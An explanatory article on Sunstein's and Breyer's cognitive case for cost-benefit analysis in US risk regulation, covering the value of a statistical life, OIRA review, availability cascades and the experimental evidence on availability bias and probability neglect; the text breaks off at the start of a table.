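# Cost-benefit analysis as a corrective for availability bias and probability neglect

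## What are cost-benefit analysis, availability bias and probability neglect?

Cost-benefit analysis is a method for deciding whether a policy is worth having. The analyst lists the policy's good and bad effects, quantifies them, converts them into money where possible, and compares the totals. Since 1981, US presidents have required federal agencies to do this for their most expensive regulations. Economists usually defend it on grounds of efficiency, because a government that skips it may spend a lot of money for little benefit.

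Another defence of cost-benefit analysis is the cognitive argument. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who later ran the White House office that reviews regulations, argues in *Cognition and Cost-Benefit Analysis* that the best case for the method is psychological. People and governments make predictable mistakes about danger, and adding up costs and benefits corrects those mistakes, whatever one thinks of economic efficiency. Stephen Breyer, a federal judge who joined the Supreme Court in 1994, made a related case in his 1993 book *Breaking the Vicious Circle*. Most of the debate since then has concerned chemicals, air pollution and nuclear power, but the argument is general enough to apply to harms with no precedent, such as a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence.

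Sunstein's list of mistakes includes noticing a policy's benefits but not its costs, looking at each case in isolation, and availability cascades, in which each public expression of a fear makes the fear seem more plausible and riskier to question. Two others matter most here. Availability bias is misjudging how likely a harm is because examples of it come to mind too easily, or not easily enough. Probability neglect is reacting to how bad a harm would be while giving little weight to how likely it is.

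### Putting a price on risk

The US Environmental Protection Agency's guide *Mortality Risk Valuation* defines the cost of an environmental policy as the dollar value of the resources used to reduce pollution, and the benefit as the maximum people would be willing to pay for the result. Researchers measure willingness to pay through surveys or by looking at how much extra people pay for a safer car or a smoke detector, and how much extra employers have to pay for dangerous work. The agency's standard figure for preventing a death is based on 26 studies, of which 21 examined wages and five were surveys.

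That figure is called the value of a statistical life. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100 to cut their own chance of dying next year by 1 in 100,000. If all of them get the reduction, the group can expect one fewer death, and together they would have paid $10 million. The value of a statistical life in this group is therefore $10 million, or $100 divided by the 1-in-100,000 change in risk. It measures how people value small changes in their own safety, not what they would pay to save a particular person from certain death. EPA has proposed replacing the term with "value of mortality risk reduction" because readers keep mistaking it for a price on a human being.

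Agencies do not all use the same value of a statistical life. EPA's default is $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, which its analysts update to the year of the analysis. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives a current value of $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. The department's value for 2012 was $9.1 million, and it has increased since then because prices and real incomes have risen.

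A policy passes a cost-benefit test if its total benefits exceed its total costs. Some people will usually still lose. The justification is that the winners could, in principle, compensate the losers and still be better off, though the test doesn't require them to. Because the totals don't show who gains and who loses, EPA treats the result as one consideration among several.

### How a major US rule passes through review

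*Executive Order 12866* (Clinton, 1993), the governing document, tells agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of every available option, including not regulating, and to act only if the benefits "justify" the costs. This standard is looser than the one in Ronald Reagan's 1981 order, which required benefits to outweigh costs. Clinton's order directs agencies to consider effects that are hard to quantify alongside those they can put in figures.

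The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a small office within the White House budget agency, runs the review. *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (Clark, 2025) explains the procedure to agencies new to it. An agency first identifies a problem, typically a market failure, such as when a factory does not pay for the harm its smoke causes. It tells OIRA what rules it is planning, and OIRA decides which are significant enough to review. A rule that may affect the economy by $100 million or more in a year needs a full analysis under a manual called Circular A-4. The agency then has to describe what would happen without the rule, estimate the effects of the rule and its alternatives year by year, and present the important uncertainties. For rules with effects above $1 billion, it has to analyse the uncertainty formally and quantitatively.

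It also has to discount, which means reducing the value of future sums more the further off they are. The guidance calls for results at both 3% and 7%. The choice of rate matters a lot for slow-acting dangers. A benefit of $100 arriving in thirty years counts as about $41 today at 3% and about $13 at 7%.

When the draft is ready, OIRA circulates it to other parts of the government and generally has up to 90 days to finish its review. It can clear the rule, clear it with changes, or return it to the agency, for instance because the analysis is poor or does not support the rule. It can also send a "prompt letter" suggesting that an agency take up a problem. After clearance, the agency publishes its proposal, normally gives the public at least 60 days to comment, and then submits the final version to OIRA for review.

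Companies and advocacy groups can then sue. *Durable Changes in White House Regulatory Review* (Graham and Noe, 2026) describes a line of cases in which judges struck down rules because the agency had failed to weigh costs against benefits. In the best known, *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a regulation is not "appropriate" if it does significantly more harm than good. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Court stopped deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes, and Graham and Noe expect this to make weighing costs and benefits harder to avoid. Both worked at OIRA and favour the trend.

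The Congressional Research Service's *Cost-Benefit Analysis in Federal Agency Rulemaking* describes cost-benefit analysis as one of several inputs into a decision, alongside the statute's requirements and the current administration's priorities. Congress can also rule the analysis out, as it did for national air quality standards under the Clean Air Act. According to EPA, the Safe Drinking Water Act is the only federal environmental statute that explicitly calls for a formal analysis of this kind.

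The system is also changing. Donald Trump left the 1993 order in force and in 2025 extended it to formerly exempt bodies such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. But Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi (2026) argue in *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* that other measures have severely weakened the system. Agencies must now repeal ten rules for each new one and show that the savings cover the new rule's costs, a comparison that leaves out benefits. For repeals of rules that an agency considers plainly unlawful, the budget office has dropped the analysis and cut the presumptive review period to 14 days. In January 2026, EPA stopped calculating the economic value of better health when it sets air pollution limits, as Feldscher (2026) reported in *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution*. The agency said the estimates were too uncertain. Fraas and colleagues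 reply that compliance costs remain in the analysis in dollars, so the health effects will just become less prominent. Others would narrow the requirement for different reasons. In November 2026, Speck (2026) relayed a proposal from Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant of the Tax Law Center to exempt tax and transfer rules from the requirement, in *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates*.

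### Two different errors about risk

People rarely have statistics to hand when they think about a danger, so they judge how likely it is by how easily examples come to mind. Psychologists call this shortcut the availability heuristic. It often works well enough, since common events tend to be easier to recall than rare ones, but recall also depends on how recent and how striking an event was. Sunstein (2002) notes in *Probability Neglect* that the share of people who carry earthquake insurance jumps after an earthquake and then declines steadily as memories fade. Availability bias is the error that results when ease of recall doesn't match actual frequency.

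Probability neglect is a failure to take into account how likely a bad outcome is. Sunstein distinguishes it from caution with the example of a possible $900 loss. A person might pay $100 to eliminate a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing that sum. The average loss is only 90 cents, so this person is very cautious, but caution is a matter of taste and not in itself a mistake. If the same person would also pay $100 to eliminate a 1-in-100,000 chance, they are neglecting probability, because the risk is a hundred times smaller and their response is the same. Sunstein argues that strong emotions, especially fear, push people towards this neglect by fixing their attention on the bad outcome instead of the odds.

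Availability bias leads people to misjudge how likely a risk is, while probability neglect leads them to ignore its likelihood or to consider it without letting it affect their decisions. Sunstein's example of air travel shows the difference. After a plane crash, some of the people who refuse to fly readily agree that the risk is tiny, but their accurate estimate doesn't change what they do.

Sunstein concedes that it is often hard in practice to tell availability bias from probability neglect, because the same vivid image can inflate a person's estimate of a risk's probability and distract from that estimate. The distinction still matters because the two call for different remedies. Accurate figures should help someone who has overestimated a danger, but they may do nothing for someone who was not using an estimate. Sunstein cites evidence that discussing a remote risk can raise concern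 even when most of the discussion is reassuring. Cost-benefit analysis addresses availability bias by collecting data on frequency, and probability neglect by multiplying the harm by its probability.

Sunstein makes one large exception for Knightian uncertainty, where nobody can assign probabilities, and allows that focusing on the worst case may then be sensible.

Both errors can produce too little concern as well as too much, though critics of regulation sometimes read them only as a theory of public hysteria. A danger that nobody can picture will seem rarer than it is, and government may then control it too weakly. Probability neglect can also reduce concern when people sort the world into "safe" and "unsafe" and treat the risk of anything "safe" as zero. Sunstein suggests that people who feel warmly about alcohol, cigarettes or herbal cures tend not to think about the risks, even when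 the probability of harm is not low. One person can reasonably ignore a risk of 1 in 500,000, but a regulator responsible for 200 million people who all face it should expect 400 cases.

### Two hazards

The public and a cost-benefit analyst can rank hazards very differently. Suppose two hazards each threaten a million people. A vivid one, such as a type of explosion that leads the evening news, causes one expected death a year. A dull one, such as an invisible pollutant that contributes to ordinary-looking heart disease, causes 50. Removing either would cost $100 million a year, and the value of a statistical life is $10 million.

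| | Vivid hazard | Dull hazard |
|---|---|---|
| People exposed | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Expected deaths per year | 1 | 50 |
| Each person's yearly risk | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Yearly cost of removal | $100 million | $100 million |
| Value of deaths prevented | $10 million | $500 million |
| Net result | −$90 million | +$400 million |

Each programme costs $100 per person across the million people. The reduction in risk is worth $10 to each person in the vivid case and $500 in the dull one, so only the programme in the dull case is worth its cost. This result holds for any value of a life between $2 million and $100 million, and the official US figures are well within that range.

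The public may well demand the opposite, and either error could be the cause. If people believed that the explosions killed 60 a year and the pollutant five, their ranking would follow logically from bad data, which is availability bias. If they knew the true numbers but still demanded action on the explosions because they found them so horrible to think about, that would look like probability neglect. The demand might also not be an error, since people may reasonably care more about some kinds of death than others. The EPA has considered valuing cancer deaths more highly, partly because people dread them. In this example, though, dread would have to make a death in an explosion worth more than ten ordinary deaths for the benefits of removing the hazard to exceed the cost.

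The example also shows that the cognitive argument depends on three claims. The first is that people misjudge risks, so their ranking of the two hazards is mistaken. The second is that governments follow the public, spending public money on the explosions and leaving the pollutant alone. The third is that analysis corrects the result, which takes more than accurate figures. Each of these claims could be true while the others are false. Voters might be badly wrong about explosions in a country whose agencies largely ignore them. Or an agency might calculate both net figures correctly and still remove the vivid hazard because a statute requires it or the president has promised it.

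## How is cost-benefit analysis supposed to protect regulators from public panic?

In *Breaking the Vicious Circle*, which grew out of lectures he gave at Harvard in 1992, Stephen Breyer asked how intelligent regulators trying to do their jobs sensibly could still make things worse. Zubler (1994) explains in a book note that Breyer found three faults in the way the United States regulated small health risks: tunnel vision, random agenda selection and inconsistency.

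### Breyer's vicious circle

Regulators have tunnel vision when they pursue a single goal so far that the last bit of safety costs much more than it is worth. At a toxic waste dump in New Hampshire, the soil was already clean enough for a child to eat some of it daily for 70 days a year without harm. Spending another $9.3 million raised that to 245 days. The site was a swamp where no children ate dirt or were likely to, and everyone involved agreed that more than half of the volatile chemicals would evaporate by 2000 anyway. Christopher DeMuth, who later supervised regulation in Reagan's budget office, described the same habit in 1980, saying that officials who fear a conspicuous disaster will demand a 95% cut in a risk when a 90% cut would cost half as much.

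Breyer uses "random agenda selection" to mean that publicity and politics largely decide which risks an agency takes up. His evidence is a 1990 comparison by the EPA's Science Advisory Board. The public put industrial pollution of waterways near the top of its list and hardly worried about radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground, while the experts ranked radon above industrial water pollution. The federal government had no detailed ranking of its own for health and safety risks.

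The inconsistency is partly that agencies differ in how much they will spend to save a life, and partly that they neglect the harm their own rules do. Breyer's example is a set of rules on sewage disposal designed to save one life every five years. The rules made burning the waste more attractive, which would cause two additional cancer deaths a year, or ten for every life saved.

Breyer traces these faults to a circle of public perception, congressional reaction and technical uncertainty. People misjudge small risks and demand action. Congress responds, but it is badly equipped to write detailed scientific standards, so its laws are erratic and often too strict. Scientists can't settle how dangerous a chemical is, because nobody can expose people to it for decades to see what happens. They extrapolate from animal studies and short tests, using assumptions they can't prove, and the resulting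 decisions look subjective. The public grows more cynical and easier to frighten, interest groups can plausibly complain that the rules are too weak, and Congress and the agencies overreach further.

Breyer has little hope that better public information will break the cycle of fear and overreaction, because the normal mind struggles to grapple with "this inhuman type of problem". He proposes a change inside government instead. Civil servants would follow a new career path through several agencies, learning about different kinds of risk, and experienced ones would form a small central group to set priorities for the whole government. Breyer wants this group to be independent and "mission-oriented", with enough prestige and authority to be obeyed. The closest existing model is OIRA, though he thinks it needs more power, staff and scientific expertise. He hopes that competent decisions would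 slowly earn the public's trust, as the military had done, and so calm the cycle.

This remedy is an institution, and cost-benefit analysis is only one of the tools its staff would use. Stein's *Building a Better Bureaucrat* discusses the book alongside Philip Howard's *The Death of Common Sense* (1994), which also seeks a solution in giving officials more room to exercise judgment. The same calculations might achieve much less in an office that nobody trusted. Zubler notes that Congress already suspected the White House budget office of being the president's political tool, and that this suspicion may have been making the circle worse.

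The proposal caused trouble for Breyer at his Supreme Court confirmation hearing in 1994, where Senator Joseph Biden called him elitist. Sunstein defended the book in his testimony, telling the senators that Breyer opposed deregulation in health and safety and wanted to move resources from small problems to large ones so that government would save more lives. Breyer offered the new body as an experiment, and it would have to work within limits set by Congress.

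### How a fear spreads

Breyer's circle begins with the public's misperceptions. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, explain how millions of people could come to share the same misperception. Their theory combines the psychology of the availability heuristic with earlier work by Timur Kuran, an economist, on why people hide their real opinions.

Kuran and Sunstein use the example of Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built around a chemical dump. Suppose three residents are convinced that the dump is spreading cancer. A friend of theirs has no evidence of her own, but she reasons that they can't all be wrong and comes to believe it too. Kuran and Sunstein call this the informational motive. It is rational, because investigating a chemical dump is expensive and difficult, and other people's opinions are often the best evidence a person has.

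Now suppose that only A and B are alarmed. C doubts them but says he is worried, because he doesn't want to seem stupid or callous. This is the reputational motive. D learns from what others appear to believe, so when she hears three people say they are worried, she becomes worried too. She would have felt safe if she had known what C really thought.

The availability heuristic turns these two motives into a loop. As more people express alarm, the danger comes to mind more easily and seems more likely, which leads others to express alarm too. A striking event usually starts the process, but it can continue without new scientific evidence. Similar countries can therefore end up with very different beliefs about the same danger. Kuran and Sunstein give the example of nuclear power, which the French largely accepted and many Americans feared.

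Some people start these cascades on purpose. Kuran and Sunstein call them availability entrepreneurs, and they can be activists, journalists, companies or officials, with selfish or altruistic motives. Environmental groups publicise apparent disasters to win tighter regulation, and companies that want limits on lawsuits publicise the most extravagant awards of damages. Entrepreneurs can't make people afraid of anything they choose. Americans in the 1990s were much more receptive to warnings about nuclear power than to warnings about sugar, because giving up sugar would have been an obvious inconvenience. But a group with little money can beat a richer opponent if it picks the right fear at the right time, and afterwards it will seem to have been the stronger side from the start.

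The same process can hide a danger. American deer herds had grown fifty-four-fold since the 1940s and caused deaths and injuries on the roads, but the media seldom covered this and many people thought deer were harmless. People may also hide their alarm to protect their reputations. If a powerful newspaper columnist dismisses the worries about Love Canal, people whose careers depend on the columnist may pretend to be calm, and a community could ignore a grave risk.

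Officials are under the same pressure as C. An official who reads the studies and decides that a waste spill is harmless may still give worried speeches and support strict measures to avoid seeming insensitive. Members of Congress need to win re-election, and some act as availability entrepreneurs. Kuran and Sunstein's theory therefore applies to governments as well as the public, and it predicts bad policy even where officials privately know better.

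### Safeguards against a cascade

Kuran and Sunstein want institutions that slow the government down long enough to find out whether a fear is justified. They don't want to stop cascades altogether, because a cascade can alert people to a serious problem they have ignored for years. The struggle for black civil rights is one of their examples of how widely cascades occur.

Kuran and Sunstein propose a congressional committee on risk with power over both legislation and spending. It would rank dangers, publicise cases where money was going to the wrong ones, and start correcting the law. Lobbyists would certainly try to capture it, but Kuran and Sunstein expect public rankings to make special favours easier to spot. In the executive branch, outside scientists would check the evidence behind proposed rules. OIRA would get more authority to set priorities, investigate frightening claims itself,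 and publish the results. If that proved impossible, a separate "Breyer Group" could do the job. Courts would strike down rules that plainly did more harm than good, unless a statute required them.

They are more hopeful than Breyer about informing the public. They propose a website, preferably run by a private organisation, that would give the probability of each risk in terms a high-school student could follow, with more technical layers underneath. Where scientists disagreed, it would present both sides. It would also publish pairs of opinion surveys, one anonymous and one not, to show whether what people thought differed from what they were willing to say. In the Love Canal example, D might then learn that some of her neighbours had doubts.

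Kuran and Sunstein also cautiously defend laws that let producers sue over false statements about their goods. Twelve states had passed such laws, mostly covering perishable foods and deliberate falsehoods. The danger is that people who know of a real hazard will keep quiet for fear of a lawsuit, which could lead to deaths. Kuran and Sunstein admit they lack the evidence to settle the matter, but think the laws are at least as likely to do good as harm.

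Cost-benefit analysis is one item on this list. Kuran and Sunstein value it as a source of information and a "common-sensical brake" on measures that would achieve little, but they say it need not be the foundation of every decision. They hold that ranking risks is partly a matter of values, so a democracy may reasonably depart from the experts' ranking, a view that may differ from Breyer's only in emphasis. They also concede that a theory of cascades can't establish that the analysis is useful. The theory gives a reason to require the analysis, but its usefulness has to be shown in practice.

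### Sunstein's six problems

Sunstein made cost-benefit analysis central to his argument in *Cognition and Cost-Benefit Analysis*, first published as an article in 2000. The article lists six problems that the method should counteract.

Cost-benefit analysis is meant to counter the availability heuristic by having analysts estimate how often a harm occurs. An estimate may be poor, but other people can check it more easily than they can check an impression.

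The second problem is informational and reputational cascades. An official with an independent estimate of a danger doesn't have to infer its size from how worried everyone seems. The estimate may also help with reputational pressure, since it is easier to say that the figures don't support a ban than to admit to being unconcerned. This works only if the analysts are outside the cascade. Kuran and Sunstein warn that scientists may be as reluctant as anyone else to challenge a popular belief, and suggest letting reviewers remain anonymous.

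People also tend to consider only a policy's benefits or only its costs. In the published article, Sunstein describes a policy's benefits as "on screen" while its costs are not. An earlier working paper instead describes a product's dangers as on screen and its benefits as off screen. These descriptions are consistent because much of the cost of banning a product is the loss of its benefits. A person who thinks only about a pesticide's risks will see no reason to keep it, and a farmer can make the opposite mistake by thinking only about the crop. Cost-benefit analysis requires regulators to count both the costs and the benefits.

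The fourth problem is that people overlook an intervention's effects elsewhere in the system. Kuran and Sunstein describe a proposal to make young children fly in their own safety seats. If parents had to pay for another seat, some families would drive instead, and driving is more dangerous than flying. A cost-benefit analysis found that this seemingly obvious safety measure would increase deaths overall, and the finding helped to defeat it. Breyer's sewage rules have the same defect. Both regulations fail even if saving lives is the only goal.

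People also make mistakes when they look at cases in isolation. In the earlier example, a voter who considers only the explosions might well approve of spending $100 million to prevent one death, but might choose differently after seeing that the same sum would prevent 50 deaths from the pollutant. Cost-benefit analysis makes this comparison possible by putting the effects of different policies in common units. But analyzing each rule separately doesn't guarantee that anyone will compare them, which is why Breyer and Kuran and Sunstein all want an office with the power to set priorities across agencies.

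The last item on the list is intense emotion, which can lead to probability neglect. An official who finds the explosions horrifying still has to record one expected death a year. Sunstein counts even excessive fear as a real harm, and he thinks government should first try to reduce it by informing people. If that fails, a measure that calms the public may be worthwhile, provided its benefits exceed its costs.

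### Leaded petrol and the ozone layer

Sunstein claims that cost-benefit analysis not only blocks regulations but also spurs action on dangers that the public finds dull. His two main examples are leaded petrol and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals once common in refrigerators and spray cans.

Lead from car exhausts damages children's brains, but nobody can point to the moment when it happens. CFCs thin the ozone layer, which lets through more ultraviolet light and leads to additional skin cancers years later. Neither harm produces the vivid incidents that make a risk easy to recall, but an analyst can estimate how many people each affects and compare the total with the cost of using something else. Kuran and Sunstein cite case studies by Albert Nichols, who found that cost-benefit analysis helped to spur the regulation of lead, and James Hammitt, who reached a similar conclusion about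 CFCs. Kuran and Sunstein regard the phase-out of leaded petrol as amply justified, but describe the results of eliminating asbestos as mixed.

These examples show that cost-benefit analysis doesn't always favour industry and can support stricter rules, but not how often it does so. Scientists and officials had also already noticed both dangers and could quantify the harm, but a danger that nobody has thought to study won't appear in a cost-benefit analysis of something else.

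Sunstein (2005), in *The Availability Heuristic, Intuitive Cost-Benefit Analysis, and Climate Change*, applies the same reasoning to climate change, a slower and larger threat. Most of its harm lies in the future, so people may not "see" it until it is too late. The availability heuristic therefore helps to explain why they put off expensive precautions against distant catastrophes, but not why Europeans were so willing to act. Sunstein suggests that people weigh costs and benefits intuitively, with availability as one influence, and that they may support regulation without a vivid disaster when the balance seems favourable. If so, recent news influences the public less than a simple account of panic would imply.

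### Why Sunstein claims neutrality

The usual economic defence of cost-benefit analysis requires people to accept a good deal of theory, including the controversial claim that willingness to pay should determine what society does. Since rich people can pay more than poor people for the same reduction in risk, many who care about equality, rights or the natural world will reject that defence from the start.

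Sunstein's alternative is what he calls an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people endorse the same practice for different reasons without settling their deeper disagreements. An economist might want the analysis to prevent waste, an environmentalist to reveal neglected pollution, and someone chiefly concerned with the poor to learn who bears the costs. All of them have a reason to find out how many people a rule would save and how it would affect everyone else. Sunstein also discusses giving extra weight to effects on disadvantaged people, so his version doesn't have to treat a dollar as equally important to everyone.

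The claim that cost-benefit analysis is neutral is easiest to accept for its early steps, because people with nearly any view of regulation would want to know whether a rule saves ten lives or a thousand. But people who agree that a rule costs $50 million for each life saved may still disagree about whether it is worth having. To decide, an official needs a view about what matters, and a list of cognitive errors doesn't supply one. The cognitive argument therefore supports measuring a rule's effects more strongly than it supports a strict requirement that benefits exceed costs.

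### From one article to a general programme

In *Risk and Reason* (2002), Sunstein made the cognitive argument part of a broader case for basing health, safety and environmental regulation on costs and benefits. By then he was arguing mainly against the precautionary principle, the idea that government should act against a possible harm without waiting for proof. In *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), he accepts the weak version, that a lack of decisive evidence is no reason to refuse to regulate. He rejects the strong version because precautions have risks of their own. A rule against taking risks would forbid both approving a new medicine and delaying its approval. He argues that people think the principle gives clear guidance only because they notice some risks and overlook others, and availability often determines which ones they notice.

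*Laws of Fear* (2005) extends this criticism and allows more precaution against catastrophe. A hostile review in America Magazine, which puts Sunstein on industry's side of the debate, identifies three remedies in the book: an anti-catastrophe principle, which reserves special precaution for potentially catastrophic harms; cost-benefit analysis, as a corrective for excessive fear; and libertarian paternalism, which means steering people towards better choices without taking their options away. With the anti-catastrophe principle, Sunstein accepts that ordinary cost-benefit analysis isn't always sufficient, as he had already done for cases where nobody can assign probabilities.

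Sunstein then got the chance to apply the method as head of OIRA under Barack Obama. Reason's *Fear Factor*, published during that period, quotes a paper in which Sunstein and the economist Richard Zeckhauser say that the analysis should check regulations that "deviate substantially from objective evidence". The article is sceptical of this remedy because the paper also lists many cases in which government had failed to restrain such regulations. In *The Cost-Benefit Revolution* (2018), published after he left office, Sunstein treats costs and benefits as an imperfect but useful guide to people's welfare. This gives the method a clearer purpose than the 2000 article did, but also makes it less neutral, because not everyone agrees that the ultimate purpose of regulation is welfare.

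### The argument in numbered premises

Put together from these works, the cognitive argument runs as follows.

1. People who lack statistics judge a danger by how easily examples come to mind and how strongly they feel about it, so they often misjudge its probability or give it too little weight.
2. Social influence spreads these errors. Individual mistakes don't cancel out, because people learn from one another's apparent beliefs and hide their doubts.
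3. Legislators and agencies respond to the resulting demands, or to the absence of any demand. They therefore control some small dangers too strictly and some large ones too weakly.
4. Cost-benefit analysis produces better estimates of the probability and size of a policy's effects, including its costs and side effects, than officials would otherwise have.
5. Those estimates change decisions often enough to matter, either because officials accept them or because a reviewer or court has the power to insist.
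6. The analysis doesn't introduce errors, delays or political distortions that are as bad as the ones it removes.
7. Correcting these errors is desirable on any reasonable view of what regulation is for.

Conclusion: governments should require cost-benefit analysis of major rules about risk, whether or not economic efficiency is the right goal.

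## How well established are availability bias and probability neglect?

Psychologists have tested the first premise of the cognitive argument since the 1970s, mostly by asking people to estimate numbers of deaths or say how much they would pay to avoid some harm. There is good evidence that people respond too little to differences in probability, but weaker evidence that news coverage distorts their beliefs about causes of death or that fear in particular makes them disregard probability.

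### Guessing what kills people

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman introduced the availability heuristic in 1973. In one experiment, people heard a list of men's and women's names in which the names of one sex were more famous. Most listeners thought the list had more names of that sex, although it had slightly fewer. The experiment isolates ease of recall, because fame made the names easier to remember without making them more frequent. But remembering a list from a few minutes ago is very different from drawing on a lifetime of hearing about diseases and accidents.

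In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) applied the idea to real dangers. They showed 106 pairs of causes of death, drawn from a list of 41, to 111 students in Oregon and 77 members of the local League of Women Voters. For each pair, participants chose the more common cause in the United States and estimated how many times more common it was. Stroke killed 85% more Americans than all accidents combined, but only 20% of the students and 23% of the League members chose stroke. On average, the students estimated that accidents were 25 times more common. Most students also thought that tornadoes killed more people than asthma, although asthma killed about 20 times as many.

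People did better overall than these famous results suggest. They could generally pick the more common cause when it was at least twice as common as the other, and did badly mainly on closer pairs.

Lichtenstein and colleagues found that people overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones. People also seemed to exaggerate particular causes, such as homicide and tornadoes, compared with others that were about equally common. Only this second bias suggests that a risk seems larger when it is dramatic. Warning people to avoid the biases did not help.

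The first bias has held up well. *Dead Reckoning* (Hakes and Viscusi, 2003) found that people switch from overestimating deaths to underestimating them at about 1,500 deaths a year, and that better-educated people were more accurate. This bias may have little to do with vivid images, though. Someone who is unsure whether a disease kills ten people a year or ten thousand might sensibly guess something in between, which would be too high for rare diseases and too low for common ones. The bias could still distort policy. In the earlier example, people would probably overestimate the deaths from both the explosions and the pollutant, and see too little difference between them.

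People's numerical estimates also depend on the format of the question. Asking about the same cause of death in a different format can change the answers by a factor of a hundred, and can turn consistent overestimates into consistent underestimates. If a study finds that the public thinks a hazard is ten times deadlier than it is, the question's format may partly explain the result.

### Biased news, but perhaps not biased readers

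The second bias is the one that matters for theories of public panic, and later tests have supported it much less than the first. The 1978 paper based its conclusion about dramatic deaths on which causes lay above or below a fitted line, without a statistical test. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, went back to the original data and searched 816 articles for replication attempts. He found two that measured both people's judgments and media coverage, one in Germany with 45 participants and one in Switzerland with 85.

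Pachur ranked the causes of death by actual deaths, by media coverage and by people's estimates. If the news misleads people, dramatic causes should rank too high in both the coverage and the estimates. The coverage showed this pattern very strongly in all three countries. In the American newspapers of the original study, homicide received 9.6 times as many reports as suicide, although it was 23% less common. But people's estimates showed a reliable bias towards dramatic causes only in the 1978 data. When Pachur combined the datasets, the evidence favoured no such bias. His further analyses suggest that people think of deaths among their relatives, friends and acquaintances, and give less weight to deaths they know about from the news.

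Someone who counts deaths among acquaintances is still relying on memory, so this doesn't refute the availability heuristic, but it does undermine the common story that sensational coverage makes people misjudge what kills them. Pachur's result has two limits that matter for regulation. First, comparing ranks can miss mistakes about size. Someone could rank tornadoes correctly and still believe that they kill ten times as many people as they do. Second, the list left out unfamiliar causes of death. People can use what they know of their own circle to judge heart disease or car accidents, but that knowledge is little help in judging a newly discovered chemical dump, the kind of danger most likely to start an availability cascade.

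### One in a hundred thousand or one in ten million

In studies of probability neglect, researchers usually tell people the probability of a harm and see whether it affects how much they would pay to avoid it. If a person would pay $10 to remove a tiny risk of death, standard theory predicts that they would pay nearly $100 to remove one ten times as large.

The amount people will pay for insurance is nowhere near proportional to the probability of the loss. Sunstein reviews a study in which Howard Kunreuther and colleagues (2001) asked what people would pay for insurance against risks of 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 10,000,000. The average was the same for all three, although the largest risk was a hundred times the smallest. Payments were also roughly equal for risks of 1 in 650, 1 in 6,300 and 1 in 68,000.

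Each person in that study saw only one of the risks, which makes the result less surprising. Few people have a sense of whether 1 in 100,000 is a lot, and without a comparison they may just register that it is small. But the problem remains when the same person sees several risks together. In a British survey from 1985, more than 40% of respondents would pay the same amount for very different reductions in the risk of death. A survey ten years later found that people would pay only 20% more to cut the risk of a serious injury by 12 in 100,000 than to cut it by 4 in 100,000. In a study of hazardous waste, people offered less money as the reduction in risk got larger.

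Averages can also hide two very different reactions. In insurance experiments by Gary McClelland and colleagues (1993), people tended to treat a risk below some threshold as zero and pay little or nothing to insure against it. Above the threshold, they would pay far more than the expected loss. In another study, 90% of people told that the chance of dying in a car accident was 0.00000025 (1 in 4 million) per trip said they wouldn't wear a seat belt, even though the risk adds up over the thousands of trips people take.

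Questions about road injuries, contaminated oysters and pesticides on fruit have produced similar results. Insensitivity to differences between small probabilities is the most secure finding in this literature, and it doesn't depend on fear. The main weakness of the evidence is that it comes from surveys, in which nobody had to pay. Some respondents may also have ignored the probabilities they were given because they doubted them, which is a different error from believing a probability and failing to use it.

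### Does fear make it worse?

Sunstein's claim about the role of fear goes further, and he considers an experiment in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (Rottenstreich and Hsee, 2001) its clearest confirmation. Participants said how much they would pay to avoid a hypothetical experiment that carried some chance of a bad outcome. For some the outcome was losing $20, and for others it was a short, painful but harmless electric shock. The median payment to avoid losing $20 was $1 when the chance was 1% and $18 when it was 99%. To avoid the shock, it was $7 at 1% and $10 at 99%.

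A third group said what they would pay to avoid a certain shock, and their median was $19.86. Multiplying by the probability makes avoiding the 1% chance worth about 20 cents and avoiding the 99% chance worth $19.66. People offered 35 times the first amount and about half the second. Fear seems to have made them overreact to an unlikely shock and underreact to an almost certain one. Sunstein's examples are mostly of overreaction, but Zeckhauser and Sunstein (2009) acknowledge in a note to *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* that neglecting probability will also produce too weak a response to likely dangers.

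Sunstein looked for the same effect with a realistic policy question. He asked 83 law students at the University of Chicago for the most they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Half considered a risk of 1 in 1,000,000 and half a risk of 1 in 100,000. In each half, some read a plain description, and others read that the cancer was gruesome and intensely painful and ate away at the internal organs. With the plain description, the tenfold increase in risk raised the average payment from $71.25 to $194.44, or 173%. With the gruesome description, the average rose from $132.95 to $241.30, or 81%.

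Sunstein predicted this difference, but it was not statistically significant, and he calls it suggestive. It also nearly disappears when measured in dollars instead of percentages. The larger risk added $123 to the average payment with the plain description and $108 with the gruesome one. The students may have been willing to pay an extra $50 or so to avoid a worse death, while responding to the probability in the same way under both descriptions. The answer sheet may also have contributed, because its highest option was "$800 or more" and students could not specify the roughly $1,330 that a tenfold increase from $132.95 would require.

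The survey does show weak sensitivity to probability under either description. Even with the plain wording, the payments imply a value of a statistical life of about $71 million for the smaller risk and $19 million for the larger. An analyst who relied on such a survey would get a value that depended heavily on which risk the question mentioned.

Zeckhauser and Sunstein repeated the arsenic survey with 67 law students at Harvard and got a clearer result. The tenfold increase in risk roughly quadrupled the average payment when the description was plain, but hardly changed it when the description was gruesome. They report that the difference between these two effects was highly significant. However, the groups were very small, with only 13 and 15 students in the two that read the gruesome description.

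Zeckhauser and Sunstein also asked 70 Harvard students how much they would demand to accept a painful shock, either immediately after class or a year later. The students had a reason to answer honestly, because anyone who asked for less than a price set by the experimenters would be paid that price and go ahead. Some faced a 1% chance of the shock and others a certain one, but the amounts the two groups demanded did not differ significantly. Zeckhauser and Sunstein had also expected a year's wait to make the students more anxious and raise their price, but they found no reliable effect.

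| Study | Harm | Increase in probability | Increase in price |
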